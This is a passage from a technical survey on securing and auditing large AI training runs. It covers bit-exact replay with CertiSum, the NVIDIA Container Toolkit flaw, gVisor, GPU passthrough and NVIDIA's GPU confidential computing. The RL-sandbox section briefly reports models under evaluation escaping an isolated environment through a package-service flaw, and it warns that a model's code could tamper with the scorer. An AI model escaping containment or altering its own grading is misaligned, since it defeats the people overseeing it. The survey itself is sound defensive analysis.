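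CertiSum uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format that recent AMD and NVIDIA chips support directly. The numbers come in blocks of 32 that share a scale, which is always a power of two. Before scaling, each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Counted in halves, these are whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of two is at most 144. The chip adds the products in a 32-bit floating-point number, which can hold every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. The result is therefore exact if

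Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2^24 = 16,777,216,

where aₖ and bₖ are the whole numbers in the two rows that the chip multiplies.

The condition uses absolute values because a small final result can hide a large intermediate one. For example, 2^24, 1 and −2^24 add up to 1. A chip that begins with 2^24 + 1 loses the 1 to rounding and ends with 0. If the absolute values add up to less than the limit, every partial sum is also below it, whatever the order. (CertiSum separately checks that the scales keep the results within the range of a 32-bit number.)

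If a result is the sum of 4,096 products and all the blocks have the same scale, the total cannot exceed 4,096 × 144 = 589,824, which is well within the limit.

Unequal scales make the whole numbers larger, because CertiSum has to use units that suit the smallest scale in the row. Suppose one block in a row has the smallest scale and all the others have a scale 32 times as large. The numbers in those other blocks can reach 384 and the products 4,608, so the total can reach about 18.7 million, which is over the limit. Most real data is far from this worst case. When Rhyner and colleagues trained a model on web text, 99.2 per cent of the matrix results needed no more than 24 bits.

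Adding up the absolute products for every result would take about as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum therefore saves three figures for each row when it converts the numbers to 4 bits: the sum of the absolute values, the largest absolute value and the sum of the squares. These give a quick upper limit for any pair of rows. Take the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), whose products are 6 and 4, a total of 10:

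- The sum of the first row times the largest number in the second is 4 × 4 = 16.
- The largest number in the first row times the sum of the second is 3 × 6 = 18.
- The square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together is √(10 × 20), or about 14.1.

None of these estimates can be lower than the true total, so CertiSum uses the smallest, 14.1. If that is too high to pass, CertiSum tries tighter estimates that take longer to calculate. If those fail too, it recomputes the result in a wider number format that avoids rounding.

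The quick check applies to less of the training than the 99.2 per cent suggests. Attention and nearly all the weight-gradient calculations skip it and use the exact method. In the runs that Rhyner and colleagues profiled, exact kernels did 46 to 68 per cent of the matrix arithmetic.

### CertiSum on AMD and NVIDIA hardware

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with about 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. They used one GPU and then four on each platform, once with web text and once with code. The losses matched bit for bit at every step, and so did the final weights and the optimiser's saved state. With the vendors' own 4-bit multiplication software, the losses differed from the first step onward, typically by 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on code.

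The test was short, with each run covering about 820,000 tokens at 4,096 per step, compared with OPEN-1B's 400 billion. The four GPUs also never had to combine parts of the same sum. A separate test on AMD chips did require GPUs to do this. The researchers changed the number of GPUs and the division of work four times during a run, and the result still matched a run on one GPU.

The speed tests used only the MI350X, with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and up to four GPUs. Training steps with CertiSum took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer at larger input shapes, and 15.4 to 77.3 per cent longer at smaller ones, than in similar 4-bit training that allows rounding. Steps also took 16 to 22 per cent longer on code than on web text.

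How much time this adds depends on the precision the developer uses now. At the larger shapes, CertiSum ran at 1 to 1.24 times the speed of ordinary 16-bit training, so a developer who switches from 16 bits might lose no time. Training will be noticeably slower for a developer who already uses 4 bits.

The guarantee assumes that a chip returns the exact sum whenever a 32-bit number can hold it. A matrix unit that keeps too few bits while aligning the numbers would violate that assumption, so Rhyner and colleagues want engineers to check it on each platform, possibly with tests like those behind Hawkeye. The rest of the model has to match too, so the researchers used shared lookup tables, for example, for some functions that chips may calculate differently.

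### Accepting small differences instead

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) doubt that exact replay is practical across different chips and try to measure how much honest runs differ. They run a short part of the job on several types of GPU and record the range of differences in the gradients. Auditors later replay randomly chosen intervals and reject any with differences outside that range. *OVIG* compares the whole distribution of differences, so a large change to a few numbers isn't averaged away. *TAO* (2025) similarly sets an acceptable error for each operation and narrows a dispute to a single operation.

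OVIG adds only 14.3 per cent to the computation needed for a fine-tuning job, not counting the initial measurements. It caught every ordinary deviation that Su and colleagues tried, such as skipped batches and lower precision. They also simulated an attacker who knew the limits and kept every change within them, and this attacker failed to alter the model's behaviour as intended. OVIG wrongly rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest work.

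These results come from particular attacks, and a better attacker might succeed. Su and colleagues say that OVIG aims to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients, and they exclude direct attacks on the optimiser's saved state. OVIG also needs a majority of its auditors to be honest, while Verde needs only one honest provider.

### What each method asks of the trainer and auditor

| Method | What the trainer must change | What the auditor pays | Largest test |
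|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Compute at higher precision, round after every layer and store a large log; steps take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long | A replay at 1.3 to 1.7 times the normal step time | 117 million parameters, on three types of NVIDIA GPU |
| Hawkeye (Badash and colleagues) | Nothing in the chip's arithmetic, but the software must be deterministic and the auditor must know which GPU it ran on | 41 to 53 seconds for each large matrix product | Single matrix products, with no complete training step |
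| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Train in 4 bits with new matrix, attention and communication software; steps take 12 to 61 per cent longer at larger input shapes | A replay with the same software and similar extra time, on either vendor's chips | 8 billion parameters for 200 steps, on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs |

For a new training run, CertiSum looks the most promising of the three. It is the only one that researchers have tested across vendors, and it avoids the huge logs and the months of simulation. But the developer has to adopt it before training starts and train in 4 bits. Rhyner and colleagues expect the method to extend to some other formats with shared scales, although 8-bit numbers would pass the quick check less often.

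Of the three approaches, only Hawkeye's could help check a run that has already finished on ordinary NVIDIA arithmetic. The auditor would still need the original checkpoints and a full record of the order in which the software added numbers. Nobody has yet used any of the three to check a run on thousands of GPUs.

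## Containers and virtual machines for GPU jobs: the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

Nobody can yet replay the largest training runs on independent hardware, so their developers depend on keeping outsiders away from the job while it runs. A sandbox does this for an ordinary build. On Linux, the build tool starts the compiler in separate namespaces, which give it a private view of the machine's files, processes and network, limited to what the build declares. The tool may also filter system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system.

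Containers use the same Linux features, usually with looser settings. Because containers share the host's kernel, a kernel flaw may let a program in one container take over the whole machine. The risk grows as the program can reach more privileged code, and a GPU job needs to reach much more of it than a compiler does.

### What a GPU job needs from the host

The GPU driver is the largest opening for an attacker. A training program sends it commands mainly through one system call, ioctl, whose effect depends on a command number and an attached block of data. A filter that only allows or blocks whole system calls cannot separate safe commands from dangerous ones. gVisor is an open-source sandbox that began at Google, and its *GPU Support* documentation describes ioctl as a source of many bugs in any operating system. A more precise filter has to know the exact format of each command, and NVIDIA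 may change these formats in any driver release.

The job also shares memory with the GPU. Once the program has set up a transfer, the data moves without a system call for each piece. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, gives this as a reason sandboxing barely slows GPU programs, since the sandbox only does extra work on system calls. This also means the sandbox doesn't check the data. The driver and the IOMMU, a hardware unit that controls which memory addresses a device can use, determine what the GPU can reach on the host.

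Large jobs need fast networking as well. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving either operating system, and it can move data straight from a GPU to the network card. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) compared RDMA with ordinary TCP networking on 1,024 GPUs. For 8-megabyte messages, RDMA moved 2 gigabytes a second and TCP moved 0.2. For messages of 500 megabytes or more, RDMA was three to five times as fast. A firewall in the host's operating system cannot inspect this traffic, so the cluster's owner has to enforce any limits in the network cards and switches.

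### A privileged step that used the image's settings

On most systems with NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects a container to the host's driver and GPUs when the container starts. A container cannot grant itself access to the host's devices, so the toolkit uses hooks, which are programs that the container software runs at fixed points in a container's lifecycle. Some of these hooks run on the host with full administrator rights.

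In 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that one hook inherited environment variables from the image of the container it was preparing (*NVIDIAScape*). Environment variables are named settings that a program reads when it starts, and some can change how it runs. Whoever builds an image chooses its variables, so a malicious image could make the hook run the attacker's code with the hook's own rights. The contest organiser's advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on these variables before the hook starts.

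The flaw came from running a privileged program with settings from an untrusted source, and did not involve memory corruption. The common standard for containers lets this type of hook inherit the image's variables by default, and NVIDIA had not changed that default.

The attacker gained root, which is full control of the host. According to Wiz, they could then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. For example, they could change another customer's training batches in memory or replace a checkpoint before the job saved it. That customer's container image would still match its hash, so a provenance record based on the image would still look correct. One compromised host could affect a run on thousands of GPUs through the shared gradients.

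### Who was exposed, and the fix

Cloud services that run customers' containers on shared GPU machines were most at risk, since any customer could supply the malicious image. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37 per cent of cloud environments. Many of those presumably ran only images their owners had built, which made an attack harder, but an attacker could still tamper with a company's image store or persuade a developer to run an image from elsewhere. The host didn't have to be reachable from the internet, because the attack arrived inside the image.

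Wiz's researchers showed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for demonstrating unknown vulnerabilities. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz described the flaw publicly two days later. The flaw is rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The CVE Program's entry, *CVE-2025-23266*, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had recorded no exploitation by 18 July, only a day after Wiz's post.

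The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, though only in one mode before 1.17.5. Version 1.17.8 fixed it. Administrators who could not update immediately could turn off the hook that handles CUDA compatibility libraries. Those who had installed the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPUs across a cluster, had to update it through that tool. Customers who rented only a container had to rely on the cloud provider to make these changes.

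Wiz had already disclosed another serious flaw in the toolkit in 2024, which also gave an attacker control of the host. The public vulnerability database GCVE lists another from February 2025, which NVIDIA fixed partly by no longer putting the container's CUDA compatibility libraries in the default library folder. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that shared services need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation.

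Plain containers remain popular because they barely slow programs down. dstack, which makes software for managing AI clusters, found that containers on AMD GPUs communicated between machines as fast as programs outside containers. But containers need direct access to the network hardware to reach that speed. In tests by Red Hat (2025), a cluster of H100s trained three times as fast when containers had their own direct connection to the network card as when they used virtual network cards. Adding RDMA made little further difference at the model size tested. IBM measured much larger gains, but only for communication, which takes up only part of each training step.

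### Filtering GPU calls with gVisor

gVisor puts a second layer of software between the container and the host. Its own program, the sentry, handles the system calls that would otherwise go to the Linux kernel. When the sentry needs help from the real kernel, a filter restricts which calls it can make. An attacker who exploits a bug in the sentry therefore still has to get past the filter.

For GPU jobs, gVisor adds a component that forwards commands to NVIDIA's driver, but only those on a fixed list. The developers compiled the list by running many GPU programs and recording the commands they used. The component also needs the command formats for each driver version, so it works only with selected versions.

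This protects the host from many general Linux flaws, including some that have let programs escape from containers. It is much less effective against flaws in NVIDIA's driver. gVisor forwards every command on the list, including any that the driver mishandles, and it doesn't check the memory areas that the GPU uses for direct transfers. The gVisor documentation therefore tells users to keep NVIDIA's driver up to date with or without the sandbox. The toolkit's flaw was in a set-up step that the host performs before the job runs, and a filter on the running job doesn't automatically protect that step.

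The developers call the overhead negligible but give no figure. Their claim is plausible for a job that spends most of its time calculating on the GPU. Until recently, the lack of fast networking was a more serious obstacle to large training jobs. gVisor's *RDMA Support* now describes training across several machines, with direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. gVisor supports the Mellanox ConnectX and Amazon Elastic Fabric Adapter families of network card. It cannot save and restore a whole sandbox that uses RDMA, but the training program can still write its own checkpoints.

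### Giving a virtual machine the whole GPU

Each virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel. The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, separates them from the host. With GPU passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a complete physical GPU to one virtual machine. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains that the host's normal driver gives up the GPU and the program inside the virtual machine controls it directly. An attacker who exploits the NVIDIA driver then controls only that virtual machine's kernel, and still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to reach the host. Running each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine would have limited the toolkit's flaw in the same way.

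Passthrough also helps with provenance because the virtual machine's image can include the whole driver, so the customer can choose the driver's version and record its hash. The GPU's firmware still comes from outside the image. The provider also has to reset the GPU before giving it to anyone else, because the previous customer had direct control of it.

Measurements of the slowdown from virtualisation vary. Gershon and colleagues found that a tuned virtual machine with eight A100s was at most 5 per cent slower than the same server without virtualisation. For example, one translation model trained at 140,000 words a second instead of 147,000. The tuning was essential because it made the network 2 to 10 times as fast as it was with the default settings.

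Bitchebe and Balmau (2025), in *MaLV-OS*, measured a larger slowdown on an older server with eight V100s, where training took 13 per cent longer on average. The slowdown reached 37 per cent for a model that outlines kidney tumours in medical scans, when it used all eight GPUs. This model needs a lot of data preparation on the CPU, where virtualisation has its own overhead, and adding GPUs does not speed up that part. A language model that reads text already converted to tokens needs little preparation, so IBM's result is probably a better guide for such a model. Bitchebe and Balmau expect bigger losses on newer GPUs such as the A100, but IBM's measurements don't show them, at least with careful tuning.

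Alibaba uses passthrough in its public cloud. *Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes "secure containers", each of which runs in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The researchers trained several language models on 256 GPUs and found almost the same speed in secure containers as in ordinary ones.

Starting these containers used to be slow. A GPU or network card writes to fixed physical addresses, so the host must not move the memory behind them. The hypervisor had to lock all of a container's memory before it started, which typically took 390 seconds for 1.6 terabytes. Alibaba's newer system locks memory only when a device first uses it, so a container of that size starts in about 20 seconds. The delay hardly matters to a run that lasts weeks, but it adds up for a service that starts many short jobs.

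The faster method locked memory in two-megabyte blocks, and a block could include the address of a control register on the network card. If the operating system later reused that address for GPU commands, the GPU would access the network card instead of memory and cause unrecoverable errors. Lu and colleagues fixed this problem by giving the register a separate address range. Alibaba's virtual network devices also share one hardware identity, so keeping customers apart depends on access rules in the network card and its driver as well as on the hypervisor.

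### Splitting one GPU with MIG

Some jobs don't need a whole GPU. In Bitchebe and Balmau's tests, average GPU use ranged from 18 to 62 per cent, which gives cloud providers a strong reason to share GPUs. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides supported GPUs into partitions, each with its own processors and share of memory, so different customers can use the same GPU at the same time.

Hardware separates the partitions, so one job cannot simply read a neighbour's memory or use its processors. The partitions still share one physical GPU, its firmware and, in a container system, one host driver. Attacks such as GPUHammer raise the separate question of whether one customer can disturb another's data in the physical memory.

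The main drawback of MIG is that a busy job cannot borrow capacity from an idle partition. Software can share a GPU more flexibly, but it has to intercept calls to the driver and track memory use. *GPU-Virt-Bench*, a benchmark for such software, measures the delay from each of these tasks separately. MIG is of little use for a large training run, which needs many complete GPUs, but it suits small experiments and inference. gVisor does not currently support the device files that control MIG.

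### A dedicated cluster

A developer can also avoid sharing servers with other customers by running its own cluster. IBM runs its Vela system in its public cloud, but it built a separate on-premises cluster, Blue Vela, for its largest training jobs. IBM's stated reasons are more about speed of development than security, but if one company controls every machine, an outsider cannot rent other GPUs on the same server and attack from there.

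The owner has to pay for machines that may sit idle, and the cluster's isolation depends on how closed its network is. Employees, imported software packages and downloaded models can bring in hostile code. Perot points out that many models come in a Python format that can run arbitrary code when loaded. Restricting outbound traffic makes it harder for such code to fetch instructions or send out weights.

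### Which methods can carry a large run

| Method | Boundary | Measured cost | What stays exposed | Thousands of GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain containers | A shared Linux kernel | Almost none, with direct network access | The kernel, driver and set-up tools | Yes |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel and a list of permitted driver commands | "Negligible", according to its developers | Driver flaws in permitted commands, and GPU memory transfers | Possible over RDMA, but not yet demonstrated |
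| Virtual machine with whole GPUs | The hypervisor and IOMMU | 0 to 5% when tuned; 13% on average in a less favourable test | The hypervisor, firmware and network card | Yes |
| MIG | Partitions within one GPU | Capacity that other partitions cannot use | Shared firmware, hardware and sometimes the driver | No |
| Dedicated cluster with restricted traffic | Separate machines and a controlled network edge | Idle machines and the work of bringing inputs inside | Insiders, imported software and permitted connections | Yes |

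IBM runs Vela's servers as virtual machines, which shows that virtualization is practical at this scale. Gershon and colleagues found that network performance held up well as they went from 32 to 1,752 GPUs. IBM accepted the small slowdown because virtual machines let its staff move servers between training and other work within minutes.

One virtual machine per server, with all of the server's GPUs passed through to it, looks like the best choice for a run on rented hardware. It gives stronger protection than a container but is a few per cent slower. A dedicated cluster can use the same arrangement to limit what a compromised job can do. None of these methods protects a customer from the machine's operator, who controls the hypervisor. Confidential computing for GPUs is meant to provide that protection.

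### Cutting off the network

A hermetic build has no network access, but the machines in a training job must exchange gradients. The closest equivalent is to isolate the whole cluster. Its machines can communicate with one another over RDMA, while switches block everything else except a few approved services.

Streaming training data conflicts with this rule, but text can easily be stored locally instead. At four bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4 would take up about 132 terabytes, which could fit on 11 of IBM's Vela servers, each with 12.8 terabytes of local storage. A developer can copy in a frozen snapshot, check its hash and then close the connection. Large video collections would be much harder to store this way, and a live source cannot be frozen without changing what the model learns from.

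Checkpoints also need a route out of the cluster. Each checkpoint of a model a thousand times the size of OPEN-1B, saved in the same format, would take up about 16 terabytes. If the job has a connection fast enough to send such files to remote storage, an attacker could also use it to steal the weights. The job could instead write to storage inside the cluster, where a separate service signs each checkpoint and copies it out. If the job's credentials let it add files but not overwrite old ones, an attacker who takes over the job cannot alter earlier checkpoints.

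Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because its tasks may require running untrusted code, installing packages or using the internet. If this code ran on the training machines, it would be close to the weights and the GPU driver.

Companies that have published their designs generally run the tasks on separate machines from the model. Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* puts the model on GPU workers connected by RDMA and runs the tasks in gVisor sandboxes on another group of machines. The two groups use different container images with the required packages already installed, which reduces the need for downloads during training. Google Cloud and the software company Anyscale have also added gVisor sandboxes to Ray, a widely used system for distributing AI work. IT Brief UK reports that the sandboxes are available from Ray 2.58.

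The Chinese technology company Tencent has made gVisor its default sandbox for agentic reinforcement learning. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that the company runs millions of these sandboxes a day. Before relying on gVisor, the engineers compared it with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times and fixed the problems they found. Compatibility affects the training result as well as convenience. If a correct program fails only because of the sandbox, the model gets a low score for a good answer.

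Modal, a cloud company, isolates customers' code with gVisor or virtual machines and also rents out GPU clusters with RDMA. Its investor Amplify Partners reports that one major AI laboratory runs about 100,000 Modal sandboxes at once for reinforcement learning. Sandboxes have to start quickly because the model keeps changing while they run, and if results arrive late, it is trained on answers that an older version produced.

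Restricting the sandboxes' own network access still leaves some routes out. Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* mentions an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which models under evaluation escaped an isolated environment through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages. Even a sandbox with no internet access must return results to the trainer, which uses them to change the weights. The trainer should therefore treat these results as untrusted input, and the program that scores answers should run where the model's code cannot alter it.

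## NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs

A virtual machine helps protect the host from the job, but the operator's hypervisor can still read and rewrite the virtual machine's memory, including the training data, the weights and any signing keys. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the operator cannot read or alter through software.

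Server processors had TEEs before GPUs did. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both support confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the operator never has. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine because the driver runs there and sends the GPU its commands. Customers don't have to change their programs to use this mode.

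*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's threat model. The attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware, tamper with traffic between the processor and the GPU, and try to install different firmware on the GPU. The design does not stop an operator from switching the machine off, and the threat model excludes attacks that open the GPU's package to probe the circuits inside.

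### From start-up to the release of keys

Suppose a developer wants to train on a private dataset using a rented server with one H100. The developer encrypts the dataset and keeps the key until the server has passed these steps:

1. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and measures its firmware, which means recording a hash of it. The firmware then measures the operating system.
2. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. It checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. A firewall then blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its control registers.
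3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. An H100 uses 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
4. A verifier checks two signed reports. The processor's report covers the virtual machine, and the GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration.
5. If both reports are correct, a key service releases the key to the dataset and the job can start.

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key from a secret stored in the chip and measurements of its firmware, and uses this second key to sign its attestation report. A chain of certificates connects the second key to the identity key and then to NVIDIA. The verifier sends a fresh random number with its request, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as new.

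The verifier also uses one NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and another to download the expected firmware hashes, so the check offers little protection against NVIDIA itself. If someone there signed malicious firmware and added its hash to the expected values, a GPU running that firmware would pass.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap on the customer's side of this arrangement. Many clusters use Kubernetes to manage containers, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a session with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine while both reports remain correct. ENCLAVEX therefore adds a module to the virtual machine's kernel that hashes the training program, and the key service gives the keys only to a program with the expected hash. The system also turns off the kernel's features for copying out a program's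 memory.

Attestation at start-up does not record what the job does over the following weeks, although some newer systems use attestation to sign a record of each training step. Checkpoints need separate protection because they leave the TEE for the operator's storage. The job has to encrypt and sign them. It also has to keep track of which is the latest, because the operator could otherwise return an older checkpoint with a valid signature.

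### What changed between Hopper and Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, mainly improved multi-GPU support and kept the same approach to GPU memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the firewall keeps the host out of that memory but the data inside is not encrypted. The lack of encryption explains why calculations within the GPU hardly slow down. In the paper's tests on a B300, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed.

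| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind a firewall | Unencrypted, behind a firewall |
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in a server | One, two, four or eight |
| NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink switches | Covered by attestation | Controlled by host software that attestation does not cover |

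Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all the GPUs and their four switches to one customer. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in this mode for speed. During training, NVLink traffic includes the gradients. Other customers cannot reach the links, but Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who intercepted the traffic might be able to read or change it.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink, so customers can share a server and its switches. Yin and Wang of Phala, a confidential-computing company, ran two confidential virtual machines, each with two B300 GPUs, on one server. Each machine detected only its own GPUs, and data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes a second. A bug in the host's software prevented them from testing a job on all eight of the server's GPUs.

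The host still runs the program that configures the switches. A customer can check that the GPUs are genuine and the links are working, but cannot verify this program or the routes it sets. Encryption should limit what an operator gains by misrouting the traffic. Yin and Wang still call the lack of verification a trust gap, and suggest moving the program into a virtual machine that customers can attest.

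### Racks, and the traffic between them

NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in 2026, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises "near-native performance".

The largest training runs need many racks, and a job on 32,000 GPUs would fill about 445. Such jobs depend on RDMA to move gradients directly from a GPU to a network card. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode blocks these transfers.

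The gradients then have to take a longer route, from the GPU to the virtual machine on the same server, across the network to another virtual machine, and from there to the other GPU. The virtual machines can encrypt the traffic, but it will be slow. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved between a GPU and its virtual machine at about 10 gigabytes a second, while four GPUs in one server combined data over encrypted NVLink at 156 gigabytes a second. The tests did not measure training across servers.

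The TDISP standard should remove this detour by letting a virtual machine admit a GPU or network card to its TEE. The device could then use the machine's private memory directly, and hardware would encrypt the traffic. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, RDMA could work inside the TEE. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support for the underlying encryption in February 2026, but the notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still listed only the slower method for both Hopper and Blackwell.

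For now, a developer can protect a training run within one server, and perhaps soon within one rack. A developer training on thousands of GPUs would have to accept much slower communication or leave confidential mode off.

### How much speed a job loses

Most of the delay occurs when data enters or leaves the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a staging buffer. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. On the B300, this slowed transfers to the GPU from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Checkpoints also pass through a staging buffer, and copying 200 gigabytes out of one GPU would take about 17 seconds instead of 3.5.

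Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured how this affects complete jobs. On one server with eight B200s, they ran each job twice on the same GPUs and disks, changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and whether the virtual machine was confidential.

| Job | Normal | Confidential | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text on one GPU, standard software | 11,137 tokens/s | 6,805 tokens/s | 39% less output |
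| Generating text on eight GPUs, adapted software | 2,586 tokens/s | 2,493 tokens/s | 3.6% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13.95 s per step | 15.8 s per step | 13% longer |
| Training the same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s per step | 18.0 s per step | 24% longer |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s per step | 2.40 s per step | 11% longer |

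The 39 per cent loss on one GPU is mostly a software problem. Text-generation software normally copies out the latest tokens while the GPU starts on the next ones. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, the loss on another model fell below 1 per cent in their main test, although it reached 6.5 per cent for one combination of long inputs and outputs.

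Starting a GPU kernel also takes about 12 microseconds longer, because the command has to be encrypted. In a small test program that started 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When CUDA recorded the whole sequence and started it with one command, each step took only 4 per cent longer.

With these changes, inference usually loses 1 to 3 per cent of its speed, which agrees with NVIDIA's figure of up to 98 per cent of normal speed. Unmodified software is likely to lose much more. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput gap of 35 to 63 per cent on an H200, with the smallest gap at the largest batch size.

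### Why training loses more

Once a single GPU has loaded a model, the weights stay in its memory and little besides text has to cross the encrypted route. Training on several GPUs moves much more data. In Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-parameter test, each GPU computed part of every layer, and the GPUs had to add up their parts before continuing. These exchanges happened throughout every training step, and Blackwell encrypted each one.

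NVLink encryption reduced the speed of such sums from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a drop of about 16 per cent, though the paper gives it as 10. Small messages slowed more, with the delay for a short write rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Better software can reduce the number of messages, but it can't avoid encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange.

Asad and Grunseid summarise the performance loss from confidential mode in training as 10 to 13 per cent, which leaves out the 24 per cent loss for 8-bit training. They attribute the larger loss to shorter 8-bit steps, in which communication takes up a larger share of the time, but in their own figures the 8-bit steps took longer than the 16-bit ones even without confidential mode. A developer who trains in 8 bits should measure the loss before relying on the lower range.

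An earlier study found far larger slowdowns. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, tested data-parallel training, in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and the GPUs add up their gradients after working on different examples. With four GPUs, encryption made a training step 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL.

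The number of separate encryptions explains much of this. To add up one set of gradients, n GPUs pass pieces around a ring in 2(n − 1) rounds. In each round, every GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the one it receives. If the program splits the gradients into k sets, each GPU therefore performs

4k(n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions per training step. PyTorch split GPT-2-XL's gradients into 142 sets, which gives 1,704 operations on four GPUs. It uses many small sets so that the GPUs can exchange some gradients while they compute others, which normally saves time. With fewer, larger sets, the step took only three times as long as without encryption.

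These results overstate the slowdown on Blackwell. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for using several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption to run on the GPUs. They also gave each GPU only one example at a time when training GPT-2-XL, which left little computation to offset the communication. But the slowdown grows with the number of GPUs, which is a concern for large runs. With eight GPUs, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL reached 81.8 times.

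Confidential mode may also make a run harder to repeat. NVIDIA turns off precise GPU timing in this mode because an attacker could use it to infer secrets, so kernel tuning has to rely on unreliable measurements. The mode also disables a switch feature that some kernels use to send data to several GPUs at once, so those kernels need another method. An auditor who repeats the run on ordinary GPUs could get different kernels, and therefore different bits, unless the developer saved the kernel choices.

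### What an independent review could examine

Customers have to take much of this protection on trust, because NVIDIA publishes few details of how it works. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined it on a server with H100s and AMD processors, and published their review at MLSys 2026. They had the source code of NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver and of the driver that manages memory shared between the processor and GPU, so they could log what both did. The GPU's firmware and most of CUDA are closed-source, so they studied NVIDIA's patents and intercepted the messages going in and out of those components.

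They found six routes by which data or commands travel between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What is protected | What they found exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | The commands themselves | Positions in the queue, which the operator can read and change |
| Data copied through that processor | The data | The size of a transfer, which its timing may reveal |
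| Reports of memory errors | The reports | A pointer that shows when an error occurs |
| Management of shared memory | Most commands and queues | The queue of one set-up channel, though its commands are signed |
| Erasing GPU memory | The commands, by a signature | The commands' contents and the signal that erasure has finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

The exposed queue positions are the main concern for integrity. The operator cannot rewrite an encrypted command, but could change the positions to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Using this to make a chosen change to a model's weights would probably be hard, and Gu and colleagues do not report doing so. The unprotected signal creates a different risk, since an operator who falsified it might make the driver treat memory as erased when it wasn't.

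They also tested the firewall by reading the GPU's 16-megabyte register area from the host, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Some registers have to stay accessible so that the operator can manage the GPU, but without NVIDIA's documentation, the researchers could not tell whether these 1,042 were harmless.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. They recommended encrypting the queue information as well as the commands, and hiding timing differences.

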